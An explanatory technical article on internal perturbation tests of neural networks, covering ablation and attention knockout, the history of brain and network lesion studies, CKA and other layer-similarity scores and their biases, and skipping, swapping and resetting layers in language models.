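# Testing neural networks by internal perturbation: layer correlations, lesion studies and attention manipulation

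## Internal perturbation tests and the meanings of robustness

In an internal perturbation test, a researcher changes something inside an artificial neural network, keeps the input the same, and measures the effect on the output. The researcher might delete a component, overwrite its output with another value, or stop the network from using some earlier part of a text. Researchers often also measure how similar the activity in different layers is, without changing the network. The usual aim is to find out which part of a network does what. People also use the results to judge whether a network's behaviour is robust, which takes more care because "robust" has several meanings in this field.

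### Layers, activations and weights

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives from the previous layer by weights, adds the results and passes the total through a fixed non-linear function. The result is the unit's activation, and a layer's activation is the list of its units' activations. The weights are set during training and then stay fixed, but activations vary with the input. A tester can alter weights, which affects everything the network does afterwards, or overwrite activations during a single run. "Ablation" covers the removal of either weights or activations. "Lesion", a word from neurology, usually means damage to weights or to larger parts of the network.

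A language model is a network that reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Most current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers and keep one running list for each position in the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this list, called the residual stream, as a channel that does no processing of its own. Every layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back. In the model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines, the stream holds 4,096 numbers per position, and 32 layers write to it in turn, each through an attention block and then a feed-forward block.

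Attention blocks move information between positions. Each contains several attention heads that work in parallel. For the current position, a head computes a score for that position and every earlier one (later positions are out of reach) and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. It then adds a weighted sum to the stream:

output at position i = Σⱼ a(i, j) · x(j) · W

Here x(j) is the stream at position j, a(i, j) is the attention weight on that position, and W is a fixed matrix that determines what the head copies. As Elhage and colleagues point out, where a head copies from is separable from what it copies, so a tester can interfere with the first and leave the second alone. Feed-forward blocks work on one position at a time. Their units, called neurons, typically outnumber the entries of the stream four to one.

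After the last layer, a final matrix (the unembedding) converts the stream into one raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Because each component only adds to the stream, the logits are a sum with one term for the original token, one for each head and one for each feed-forward block. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) sets out this decomposition. Ablating a component removes its term from the sum, but it also changes the terms of later components, because they read a stream that lacks the removed output.

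To put a number on behaviour, testers commonly take the log-probability of the correct token. It is 0 when the model is certain of the right answer, about −0.69 at a probability of one half, and about −4.6 at one in a hundred. Perplexity averages this over a text of N tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log p(correct token))

A perplexity of 20 means that the model is, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Because perplexity averages over all kinds of tokens, a model could lose one specific ability with little change in the score. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) makes the related criticism that perplexity shows that a damaged model is getting worse but little about how.

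### One copying task, three tests

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) explains how transformers copy using the text "the cat sat on the mat. The cat", which the model should continue with "sat". In an early layer, one attention head adds information to the residual stream at "sat", recording that the previous token was "cat". In a later layer, another head, called an induction head, matches the second "cat" with this information. It then puts most of its attention weight on "sat" and copies that token's identity forward, which raises the logit of "sat".

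English text is a poor test of copying, since a model might predict "sat" from what it learned in training. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) therefore uses a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact repeat. Nothing in the weights helps to predict random tokens, so any improvement on the second block comes from copying.

To compare two layers, a tester would feed the model many such texts, record both layers' activations, and compute a layer correlation, which measures the degree to which texts that lie close together in one layer also lie close together in the other. The most common score is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which runs from 0 to 1. The arrangement of texts might shift sharply around the layer with the induction head, which would hint at where to look.

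Ablating the head is more direct. The tester runs the same text with the head's output replaced by zero or a stand-in value, and measures how far the log-probability of "sat" falls. In an attention knockout, all the heads stay in place, but the tester blocks their attention from the second "cat" to the first "sat". If the prediction fails, the model was getting the word directly from that position. If the prediction holds, the information may have travelled by another route, for instance through the tokens in between, or the prediction may never have depended on it.

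### Observing and intervening

Of these tests, only the ablation and the knockout intervene on the network, while a layer correlation is observational. Millière and Buckner follow the interventionist account of causation, on which X is a direct cause of Y if some change to X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. They illustrate the difference between containing information and using it with block letters thrown into a pond. A good enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond doesn't use it. Similar patterns in two layers could likewise reflect information that nothing downstream depends on. If a tester compares a layer before and after a lesion, the lesion is the intervention and the correlation only measures its effect.

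Attention weights are also observations, though they look like explanations. The standard way to find induction heads is an induction score. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) computes it on a sequence of 1,000 common tokens repeated once. The score is the average weight that a head puts, from each token in the second copy, on the token that followed its first occurrence. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), the scores across eight small open models ranged from 0.869 to 0.978, compared with about 0.011 for a random head. Ablating those high-scoring heads did clearly more damage than ablating other heads in only three of the models, and in the GPT-2 family the effect was weak or not significant. Removing the feed-forward block of the same layer did as much harm or more. In the smallest model, Pythia-70M, removing the block lowered the study's measure of learning from context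 by 2.16, compared with 1.41 for removing the head. A near-perfect score therefore identifies a head that behaves like a copier, but measuring how much the model relies on that head requires ablation.

Neuroscientists also distinguish correlational from causal evidence. In *How Do We Connect Brain Areas with Cognitive Functions?*, Verma and Kumar (2022) classify functional brain imaging as correlational because it measures blood oxygen as a proxy for neural activity, and they consider lesions strong causal evidence.

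### What "selective attention" means

In psychology, selective attention means favouring some incoming information over the rest, as when someone follows one voice in a noisy room. In work on transformers, the phrase often means only that attention weights are uneven. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) uses it this way to describe induction heads in Llama-2-7B that put strong weight on a repeated word.

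Attention weights may not correspond to attention in the psychological sense. A transformer has many heads, each with its own weights at every position, so the whole model may not be attending to any one thing. A large weight also need not have a large effect. As Ferrando and colleagues note, the weights leave out the size of the vectors they multiply, and a head that puts nearly all its weight on a token may still add very little to the stream. Changing attention weights is a precise operation on a network, but the claim that the result resembles a psychological lapse of attention needs evidence from behaviour.

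### From brain lesions to lesioned networks

The logic of ablation and the main dispute about it both come from neurology. In the nineteenth century Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' brains and concluded that cognitive functions are spread throughout the cerebrum. Paul Broca reached a different view in 1861 from the case of Louis Victor Leborgne, a patient who had lost all speech but the syllable "tan". At autopsy Broca found a lesion in the left frontal lobe and took it to be the cause. Karl Lashley later injured between 14 and 50% of the cortex in 19 rats that had learned a maze. According to *Analysis and/or Interpretation in Neurophysiology?*, a history of Lashley's exchange with the physiologist F. J. J. Buytendijk, Lashley argued from the results that brain functions must be distributed, as Flourens had concluded.

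The place where damage produces a symptom may not be the place that performs the function. *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.* (Thiebaut de Schotten, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2015) mapped the lesions of three famous patients onto the nerve tracts of 129 healthy adults. In each patient, the damage cut connections to areas far from the injury. Similarly, deleting a head in a transformer removes input to every later component that would have used its output. Neuropsychologists partly guard against this problem by looking for a double dissociation, in which one lesion abolishes one ability but spares another, and a lesion elsewhere does the reverse.

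Connectionist researchers, who model the mind with small neural networks, took up lesioning in the 1980s. The best-known case is Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice's 1991 network, which Plaut and Shallice (1993) describe in detail in *Deep Dyslexia*. It learned to map the spelling of 40 short words onto 68 features of meaning ("has legs", "found on farms") through about 3,300 connections. Hinton and Shallice then removed units or connections, or added noise to the weights, and classified the resulting errors. The damaged network made visual errors such as "cot" for "cat", semantic errors such as "dog" for "cat", and mixed errors such as "rat" for "cat". Patients with deep dyslexia, an acquired reading disorder, make the same mix of errors.

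People were surprised that, with one exception, lesions at every site produced all three kinds of error at rates above chance, although damage early in the network produced relatively more visual errors and late damage relatively more semantic ones. Anyone who inferred from the errors alone that the network had separate faulty modules for spelling and meaning would have been wrong.

The performance of these networks also declined gradually as damage grew, because processing was spread across many units. Connectionists called this graceful degradation. In an earlier network by Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski, the loss of any one of the 20 intermediate units made only 1.4% of responses wrong.

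Language models have now replaced those small networks, which *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) argues were too limited to reproduce the range of human language disorders. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* reviews work in which most attention heads could be removed with little loss, and other work in which removing a handful of neurons reduced a model to repetitive noise. It also searched for sets of heads whose removal makes a model talk like a person with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. According to a trained classifier, the search succeeded in 38 of 42 combinations of model, speaking task and target disorder. This is good evidence that such lesions exist but little evidence of how common they are, since the search kept removing heads until the classifier detected the symptom.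 *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) found that damage to attention and damage to feed-forward blocks lead to different symptoms, and warns against equating either component with a region of the brain.

### Three properties called robustness

Graceful degradation is a form of damage tolerance in which perturbing a network's internal parts changes its behaviour little. Copying in language models often has this property. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) found that removing one induction head from Llama-3.1-8B had hardly any effect on tasks with a pattern to continue. One reason may be that models have more induction heads than they need. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) counted 13 to 15 in ordinary models with 1.7 billion weights, using repeated random sequences. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*,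 the five heads that scored as induction heads accounted for only 60.8% of the gain from copying. Other heads in the same group provided redundancy, though removing any one of them alone had almost no effect. A small effect from a single ablation is therefore ambiguous, because the head may be irrelevant or other heads may be compensating for its loss.

Input robustness, by contrast, is how well an intact network performs when its input changes, whether through noise, a shift in the kind of material, or an adversary's choice. Millière and Buckner recount an early case from 2023, in which GPT-3 did about as well as nine-year-old children on classic stories where a character holds a false belief. Small changes to the stories then considerably reduced the performance of language models, even though the changed stories still required the reader to track that belief.

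In the remaining sense, robustness concerns the test: a result is stable if it survives a change of method, such as another way of inflicting the damage, another random choice of units, or a retrained copy of the network. Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020), in *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, compared five ways of damaging a network: cutting connections, adding noise to weights, removing units, adding noise to activations, and scaling all weights down. In a model of routine actions, every method except scaling had equivalent effects. In a model of word meaning, the effects depended on the training items. Earlier work had reported that cutting connections impairs naming in general, whereas adding noise to weights impairs the naming of animals more than that of artefacts. Guest and colleagues reproduced this with one set of training items, but with another set, cutting connections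 impaired the naming of artefacts more than that of animals. They also advise repeating any random lesion many times at each level of severity and averaging the results, since two lesions of equal size can affect quite different units.

Hinton and Shallice's experiment shows even more plainly how a lesion result can mislead. When they cut one group of connections, the network still got 75% of food words right, against 34% for the next best category. The effect disappeared when they trained a second version from different random starting weights and gave it the same lesion, so it would have been a mistake to conclude from the first result that food had a protected place in the network.

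People who report that a model withstands ablation often want to make a claim about how it will handle inputs in use. But a model can tolerate internal damage without being robust to changes in its input, as the copying task shows. Suppose a model has fifteen induction heads and loses one without harm. If the heads find the earlier word in different ways, a misspelling that defeats some of them may leave the rest working, so the redundancy protects against both the ablation and the misspelling. If all fifteen depend on an exact match, the same misspelling defeats them together and the model fails. Ablation on clean text gives the same result in both cases.

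## Measuring how similar two layers are

A layer correlation reduces two large tables of activations to one number. Comparing the tables entry by entry rarely works, since the layers may differ in size and unit 7 in one layer may be unrelated to unit 7 in another. Most scores therefore compare how the inputs are arranged relative to one another in each layer. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) proposed one such score, centered kernel alignment (CKA), for comparing neural networks.

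### From activations to a score

The procedure has five steps:

1. Choose n inputs, preferably many more than either layer has units.
2. Run the network on them and record the activations of every layer. In a language model, this means choosing token positions as well. Liu, Hsiung and colleagues (2025), in *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models*, record only the last token of each text, where attention can draw on everything before it. Kornblith and colleagues treated each of 75,804 tokens from 3,000 sentences as a separate input.
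3. Centre the activations by subtracting each unit's average over the inputs. Otherwise an offset that all inputs share would count as similarity.
4. Compute the score for a pair of layers.
5. Repeat for all pairs and plot the scores as a heatmap, with the layers along both axes.

Let X hold the centred activations of one layer, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and let Y hold those of the other layer. Linear CKA is then:

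CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Each entry of YᵀX pairs one unit from each layer and sums the products of their activations over all inputs. The entry is far from zero if the two units vary together. The Frobenius norm ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries, so the numerator measures how strongly the units of one layer vary with those of the other. The denominator measures the same thing within each layer. It keeps the score between 0 and 1, and makes it exactly 1 for a layer compared with itself.

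Comparing inputs gives the same number. XXᵀ is an n-by-n table of dot products between the activations for every pair of inputs, which is one measure of how similar the two inputs are in that layer. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two layers' tables, treated as vectors. Both tables are n by n, so the layers can have different widths. The function that computes each entry is called the "kernel". The RBF kernel, a common alternative to the dot product, gives more weight to small distances. Kornblith and colleagues got similar results with both kernels in most experiments, and most later work uses the dot product, or linear, version.

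A heatmap of layer similarity can reveal a problem in a network. When Kornblith and colleagues repeated the layers of an image classifier until it was eight times as deep, more than half of its layers had activations very similar to those of the last layer. They then trained a simple classifier on each layer's activations, and the accuracy of these classifiers stopped improving less than halfway through the network. The deeper network was also less accurate than the original, at 91.9% against 94.1%. Only an intervention can show whether such similar layers can be removed without harm.

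Similarity scores also depend on where in a layer the activations are recorded. Kornblith and colleagues found a grid pattern in a 62-layer network with residual connections, where each block adds its output to a running total. The running totals resembled one another, but the activations inside the blocks did not resemble the totals. Neighbouring layers in a transformer's residual stream can score high for the same reason, since most of the stream passes through each layer unchanged.

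### Rotation, scale and linear maps

The simplest alternative to CKA is cosine similarity, x·y / (‖x‖ ‖y‖), computed between an input's activations in two layers and averaged over inputs. It makes sense only where the two layers' units correspond, as they do along the residual stream. Reordering one layer's units changes the cosine, even though the network would compute the same function if its weights were reordered to match. Reordering doesn't change CKA, nor does any other rotation or reflection of a layer's activations, or multiplying them all by a constant.

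Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) finds a weighted sum of units in each layer such that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then finds another pair of sums, uncorrelated with the previous ones, and repeats this until no dimensions are left. A common score is the average of the squared correlations. Applying an invertible linear map to either layer doesn't change this score, even if the map stretches some directions a thousandfold and shrinks others.

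A good argument for disregarding linear maps is that the next layer begins by multiplying the activations by its weights, so different weights could undo any such map and leave the output unchanged. Kornblith and colleagues give two reasons against disregarding them. First, training depends on scale, since gradient descent learns fastest along the directions in which the inputs vary most, and networks trained from different starting weights develop similar large components. Second, if a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, a linear map can turn almost any set of activations into any other, so a score that disregards linear maps would be the same for almost all of them. For two layers with 4,096 units each, CCA on 4,000 texts would normally give a perfect score whatever the layers computed.

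To compare similarity scores, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a small image classifier from different random starting weights. A good score should rate each layer in one copy as most similar to the layer at the same depth in another. Linear CKA matched layers correctly 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and five versions of CCA between 1.4% and 15.1%.

The scores ranked differently on Transformers than on image classifiers, where CKA had done well. In translation models, all the scores found the right layer far more often than chance. In the residual stream, linear CKA was right 73.6% of the time, compared with 95.2% for the average squared CCA correlation and 98.1% for the best RBF version of CKA.

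### A four-input example

Suppose that four sentences pass through a network, and that layers A and B have two units each:

- Layer A has a large feature, (10, 10, −10, −10), and a small one, (1, −1, 1, −1).
- Layer B has the same large feature, (10, 10, −10, −10), and a different small one, (1, −1, −1, 1).

The large feature might separate English sentences from French ones, A's small feature questions from statements, and B's small feature past tense from present. All the features already average zero. Within each layer, the large feature multiplied by itself gives 400, the small one gives 4, and the product of the two is 0. Across the layers, the only non-zero product is the 400 from the shared large feature. The score is therefore

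CKA = 400² / (400² + 4²) = 160,000 / 160,016 = 0.9999

Yet no linear readout of B can recover which sentences are questions. Such a readout is a weighted sum of B's features plus a constant, and A's small feature has zero correlation with both of them. The best available readout gives the same answer for all four sentences. (A non-linear readout could succeed, because multiplying B's two features together happens to reproduce A's small feature.)

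CKA is so high because a feature's weight in the score grows with the square of its variance. The large feature has ten times the amplitude of the small ones, so it has a hundred times the variance and ten thousand times the weight. If all the features had an amplitude of 10, CKA would be 0.5. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves, by perturbing one principal component at a time, that CKA in general depends on the square of the perturbed component's variance, whereas a closely related score depends on the variance itself. Principal components are the directions along which activations vary, ordered from most to least variance.

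Other scores give quite different values for the same two layers. The table includes the orthogonal Procrustes distance, which measures the difference that remains after rotating one layer's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible.

| Score | Unchanged by | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine, averaged over inputs | Scaling | 0.990 |
| Linear CKA | Scaling, rotation | 0.9999 |
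| Procrustes distance, normalised (0 = identical, 2 = maximum) | Scaling, rotation | 0.02 |
| CCA, average squared correlation | Any invertible linear map | 0.5 |

CCA gives every direction equal weight, so half of its score depends on the small features. If those features are noise, 0.9999 is a fair summary and 0.5 is misleading. If the network needs them to tell which sentences are questions, 0.9999 is the misleading score. None of these scores can show whether the network needs the small features, because none of them involves the network's output.

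Real networks show the same effect. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding, Denain and Steinhardt deleted the principal components of the last layer of BERT, an early transformer for text, one by one from the smallest up. They counted a change as detectable once it exceeded the difference between two networks trained from different random starting weights. With CKA, they had to delete 97% of the components to reach this threshold. By then, the accuracy of a simple classifier that read a sentence's sentiment from the layer had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. The Procrustes distance reached the threshold at about 85% of components, when accuracy had fallen to 70%. A weighted version of CCA reached it at about 55%, but was too sensitive to the starting weights. It rated the seventh layers of two differently initialised networks as further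 apart than the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) ran a similar deletion test on an image classifier and put CKA's threshold at 99%.

CKA can depend heavily on the largest component of the activations. When *Geometric Stability* (2026) removed only that component from synthetic activations, CKA fell from 1.0 to 0.27.

In language models, too, a few directions can account for most of a heatmap's structure. Liu and colleagues averaged each layer's CKA with neighbouring layers in Llama-2-7B-Chat and found a marked shift between the 8th and 14th layers and little change after the 15th. The largest principal component hardly changed from layer to layer, but changes in the top three combined followed the CKA curve closely on four of five datasets (rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.95) and less closely on the fifth (0.41). A dip in such a curve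 may therefore reflect changes in only two or three of the thousands of directions.

### Too few inputs, outliers and the choice of dataset

With only two inputs, CKA is 1 for any two layers that distinguish them, because centring leaves nothing in each layer except the difference between the two. The inflation shrinks as inputs are added, but slowly. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for unrelated random activations. For two layers with p units each, it reduces to

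CKA ≈ p / (p + n + 1)

Two unrelated layers of 4,096 units each would score about 0.89 when compared on 500 inputs, but only about 0.08 on 50,000. Real activations usually vary along far fewer directions than there are units, so the scores tend to be less inflated in practice.

The inflation comes from the diagonal of each layer's table, which holds the dot product of every input with itself. These products are always positive, so they make any two tables look more alike. Debiased CKA leaves them out. Its scores range from −1 to 1, and unrelated layers score about 0.

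Murphy and colleagues show how much this bias can matter by comparing the layers of two image classifiers with recordings of people's brain activity. Ordinary CKA rose steadily from early to late layers, and it rose in much the same way after they shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the images. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled recordings and slightly positive for the unshuffled ones. Anyone comparing two layers can run the same control by shuffling the order of the inputs in one of them. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) points out that the debiased estimator corrects for a small sample of inputs but not for a small sample of neurons. This is mainly a problem for brain recordings, since a tester can usually record every unit of an artificial network.

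Debiasing doesn't help with outliers. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) compared a layer's activations with a copy in which the activations for a single input were moved further and further away. They proved that the CKA between the two falls towards a limit that is typically close to zero when there are many inputs. They also moved the activations for a whole class of images in the last hidden layer of a classifier, in a direction that kept the classes separable. CKA dropped to nearly 0, although a single linear classifier could still sort both versions with over 90% accuracy. Outliers can also inflate CKA. In earlier work that the paper cites, a few dominant inputs made large blocks of layers look similar. A simple check is to drop the inputs with the largest activations and recompute CKA.

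The choice of dataset can matter just as much, because it determines which features vary. If all four sentences in the example were English, the large feature would be constant and centring would remove it. Only the unrelated small features would remain, and CKA would fall from 0.9999 to 0 for the same two layers. Heatmaps of real models may be less sensitive to the dataset than this example suggests, since Liu and colleagues found a consistent pattern across their datasets. In five chat models, they also found that the layers with the largest shifts tended to be those where fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) later made the most difference to performance. The rank correlations between neighbour similarity and this difference ranged from −0.51 to −0.97. The relationship was weak or absent in a base model without chat training.

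### Changing the score without changing the function

Davari and colleagues then tested whether they could make a network produce any heatmap they chose. They took an image classifier with 85.9% accuracy and trained it further to match a target heatmap while keeping its original outputs. Accuracy was 85.5% when the target made all layers as similar as possible and 85.4% when it made them as dissimilar as possible. They also produced heatmaps that resembled a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, with accuracy between 85.3 and 85.7% across all the pictures they tried. In the network with maximally similar layers, training had moved some images of one class far from the rest, which is broadly consistent with their theorem on outliers.

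The experiment shows that models that behave similarly can have almost any heatmap. It doesn't show that ordinary training produces such distortions, and Davari and colleagues say that many applications may never encounter them. They are more concerned about models whose training is unknown or uncontrolled, such as downloaded ones. Researchers still use heatmaps on models of this kind. *No Free Efficiency* (Liu, Sakuma and colleagues, 2026) compares heatmaps across language models with 7 billion weights as part of a study of vulnerability to attack.

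High CKA scores can mislead even when nobody has manipulated them. Davari and colleagues compared a normally trained classifier with one that had memorised random labels and one that had no training. The early layers of the three networks had fairly high CKA but responded to drastically different visual patterns. Kornblith and colleagues had found much lower similarity between trained and untrained networks, though they tested different ones. Before attributing a high score to training, a tester should therefore measure an untrained copy of the same network.

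Davari and colleagues recommend using several scores and interpreting each result according to the kind of similarity the score measures. Ding and colleagues tested whether scores track behaviour by correlating them with differences in accuracy across thousands of pairs of representations. The Procrustes distance did consistently well, so it is sensible to use it alongside CKA. The scores sometimes predicted how differently two models would perform on unfamiliar kinds of input, but on one set of models none did better than chance, so layer similarity is weak evidence about robustness to such inputs.

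### Tracing damage through the layers

A tester can also compare one layer with itself before and after a perturbation. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020), which examines how networks lose one skill while learning another, describes CKA as suitable for comparing a network under two sets of weights. To trace the effects of a lesion, the tester runs the same inputs through the intact and damaged networks and computes the score for each layer. Layers before the lesion should score exactly 1, which is a useful check on the code. If scores keep falling in later layers, the damage is growing as it spreads, whereas a recovering score means that later layers are reducing the damage.

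CKA ignores rotation and rescaling of activations, which matters more in a lesion study than when comparing separate networks, because the weights after the lesion stay fixed and can't adapt to such changes. If a lesion reversed the sign of every activation in a layer, CKA would still be 1, but the rest of the network would receive the opposite of its usual input. If a lesion removed a component that adds the same vector on every input, centring would hide the change. Because units correspond one to one before and after a lesion, the tester can also compute the cosine, or the size of the change relative to the original activations, without centring. The cosine would reveal the reversed signs, and the relative change would reveal both problems.

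### Task complexity and damage to weights

Jankowski, Radicchi and colleagues (2025), in *Task complexity shapes internal representations and robustness in neural networks*, a study from August 2025, combined this use of CKA with a broad set of weight perturbations. They began with small networks that had one hidden layer of 64 units and learned to tell two kinds of image apart. The images came from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, a collection of clothing. In each collection, they chose the two classes that looked least alike as the easy task and the two that looked most alike as the hard one. For digits, this meant 0 and 7 against 7 and 9. They then damaged the trained networks in five ways, without any retraining:

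- *Pruning* removes the weights closest to zero.
- *Binarisation* replaces every weight with its sign, +1 or −1.
- *Noise injection* adds a random number to each weight.
- *Sign flipping* reverses the signs of the smallest weights.
- *Randomisation* shuffles weights among connections, in seven variants that preserve different properties of the network.

Before they were damaged, the digit networks were more than 98% accurate on every pair of digits, so their accuracy was of little use in predicting how well they would withstand damage. The network for the easy task withstood pruning and noise much better than the one for the hard task. After binarisation, the easy-task network was still fairly accurate, but the hard-task network was barely better than guessing.

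Some combinations of damage improved accuracy. When Jankowski and colleagues pruned the smallest weights of the hard-task network before binarising it, its accuracy rose abruptly at a certain level of pruning, and at some levels exceeded the accuracy from pruning alone. Pruning random weights or the largest ones had no such benefit. Adding moderate noise before binarisation also helped, as did flipping the signs of some of the smallest weights. This is probably because binarisation makes negligible weights as influential as important ones, so removing or scrambling the negligible weights can reduce the harm. Jankowski and colleagues warn against concluding that the smallest weights are the most critical.

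The shuffling experiments suggest that the arrangement of signs is the crucial property. Accuracy stayed high only in the variants that kept every weight's sign in place. It fell to chance in a variant that preserved the number of positive and negative connections at each unit but changed which connections were positive.

Based on these results, Jankowski and colleagues measure a task's difficulty by how much accuracy a network loses when they binarise or shuffle its weights. Across all pairs of digits, the losses from the two methods had a rank correlation of 0.96. Some of this agreement is to be expected, since both methods keep the signs of the weights and discard or scramble their sizes. The comparison of tasks still matters for lesion tests, because two networks with the same design and nearly the same accuracy can differ greatly in damage tolerance depending on what they learned to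 do. A result from an easy task may therefore not hold for a hard one.

Jankowski and colleagues then tested DistilBERT, a compact version of BERT with about 65 million weights, on finding names of people, places and organisations in text. They damaged six parts one at a time: the embedding that encodes word positions, two layers in the first transformer block, two in the last block, and the output layer. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of names that the model finds with the share of its answers that are correct. Binarising early layers made the predictions nearly random, while binarising late layers did little harm. Shuffling weights while keeping signs in place had almost no effect in the late layers. DistilBERT still performed reasonably well even after a cruder shuffle that had reduced the image networks to chance. Jankowski and colleagues attribute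 this to the residual connections, which carry information past the damaged layer.

To find out whether damage grows or fades as it passes through the model, they pruned each of the six parts in turn and computed the CKA between the original and damaged activations. When they pruned the position embedding, CKA remained high in all the layers they measured up to a pruning rate of 0.4, which removes the 40% of weights closest to zero. Beyond that rate it fell, by different amounts in different layers. The first layer of the first transformer block had a higher CKA than the damaged embedding, so some of the damage faded immediately. One plausible reason is that the model adds the position embedding to an intact word embedding.

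High CKA alone would be weak evidence that this pruning was harmless, because removing the smallest weights may mostly disturb low-variance features, which hardly affect CKA. But the F1 score, which is computed from the model's answers, also stayed high. Together, the two measurements are reasonable evidence that DistilBERT tolerates this kind of damage on this task, though both were made on unaltered text.

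## Removing, swapping and resetting layers

If two layers of a network have nearly the same activations, the network may work without one of them. The direct test is to remove a layer and measure how much worse the network performs. Testers use four operations on whole layers, all applied to a trained network without further training.

| Operation | What the tester does | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
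| Skip | Passes the layer's input on as its output | Whether the network needs the layer's contribution |
| Swap | Runs two neighbouring layers in reverse order | Whether their order matters |
| Re-initialise | Puts the layer's weights back to their values before training | Whether the network needs what training changed in the layer |
| Re-randomise | Draws new random weights from the distribution that supplied the starting ones | Whether the rest of the network depends on these particular weights |

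Re-initialising a layer requires a saved copy of its starting weights, which many published models lack. In a transformer, a tester can also skip part of a layer. *Uncovering the Redundancy in Transformers via a Unified Study of Layer Dropping* drops whole blocks, attention layers and feed-forward layers separately. A layer can appear redundant under one operation but not another, so calling it "redundant" means little without naming the operation.

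### Why residual connections matter

In a plain network, each layer's output is the only input to the next, so three layers compute f₃(f₂(f₁(x))). If a tester takes out f₂, then f₃ receives the output of f₁, which may be unlike anything it received during training. With residual connections, the running total after layer i is:

yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁ + fᵢ(yᵢ₋₁)

Skipping layer i then simply gives yᵢ = yᵢ₋₁. The next layer still receives everything that earlier layers added and lacks only one contribution.

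Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, make this visible by writing out the whole sum. For two layers it is:

y₂ = x + f₁(x) + f₂(x + f₁(x))

Removing the first layer leaves x + f₂(x), and removing the second leaves x + f₁(x). Veit and colleagues describe a residual network as a collection of paths, each going through some layers and bypassing the others. A network with n layers has 2ⁿ paths, and removing one layer eliminates half of them. A plain network has only one path, so removing any layer breaks it.

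The experiments used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Deleting any one layer of VGG, a plain network, reduced its accuracy to chance. In a residual network with 110 layers in 54 blocks, deleting a single block made a noticeable difference only if that block shrank the image, and even then the effect was modest. The error rose smoothly as more blocks were deleted at once, and was around 20% with 10 of the 54 gone. Swapping random pairs of blocks also raised the error smoothly.

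Veit and colleagues took the gradual decline as evidence that the paths work like an ensemble, a group of networks that combine their outputs and can lose a member without much harm. But removing 10 blocks leaves only about one path in a thousand, so the number of surviving paths is a poor guide to the damage. The paths also share weights, unlike the separate networks in an ensemble. We would equally expect a gradual decline if each block made a small correction to a running total.

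### Missing and swapped layers in language models

In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) repeated the deletion experiment on a transformer, skipping one layer at a time in Pythia 6.9B, an open language model with 32 layers. Skipping the first layer seriously harmed performance, but skipping any other layer raised perplexity almost imperceptibly.

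Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, added swaps and more models. They skipped each layer and swapped each neighbouring pair in four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, using a million tokens of text. After a deletion or swap, the altered model's most probable token matched the intact model's 72 to 95% of the time. The paper calls this prediction accuracy, but it doesn't measure whether the predictions were correct.

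That range describes most of the network but not its ends. Skipping or swapping the first layer was catastrophic and left the model spreading its probability over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers had a similar effect in Pythia, but GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. The middle layers tolerated both skipping and swapping, and swapping did less harm. Sun, Pickett and colleagues likewise found in *Transformer Layers as Painters* that the lower and final layers of trained transformers differ from the middle ones.

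Lad and colleagues infer that the first layer acts as an extension of the embedding, the step that turns each token into a list of numbers. Without it, every later layer receives unfamiliar input, so the damage from removing it doesn't prove that it does the most important work.

Deeper models withstood the operations better, and GPT-2 withstood them better than Pythia. Lad and colleagues suspect two reasons for GPT-2's advantage but could not separate them. GPT-2 was trained with dropout, which switches off random units and probably encourages redundancy. Its layers are also smaller, so deleting one removes fewer weights. Comparisons of damage tolerance between models should therefore report the share of weights removed as well as the number of layers.

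### Robust and critical layers

A skipped layer contributes nothing, whereas a reset layer still contributes, but with weights that don't depend on the training data. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) introduced re-initialisation and re-randomisation as tests in *Are All Layers Created Equal?* They call a layer "critical" if resetting it severely reduces accuracy. If resetting makes almost no difference, they call the layer "ambient" in the 2019 text and "robust" in the published version of 2022. They set no fixed threshold because the two kinds of layer differed sharply. Later work uses "robust", which here means that the network tolerates damage to that layer alone.

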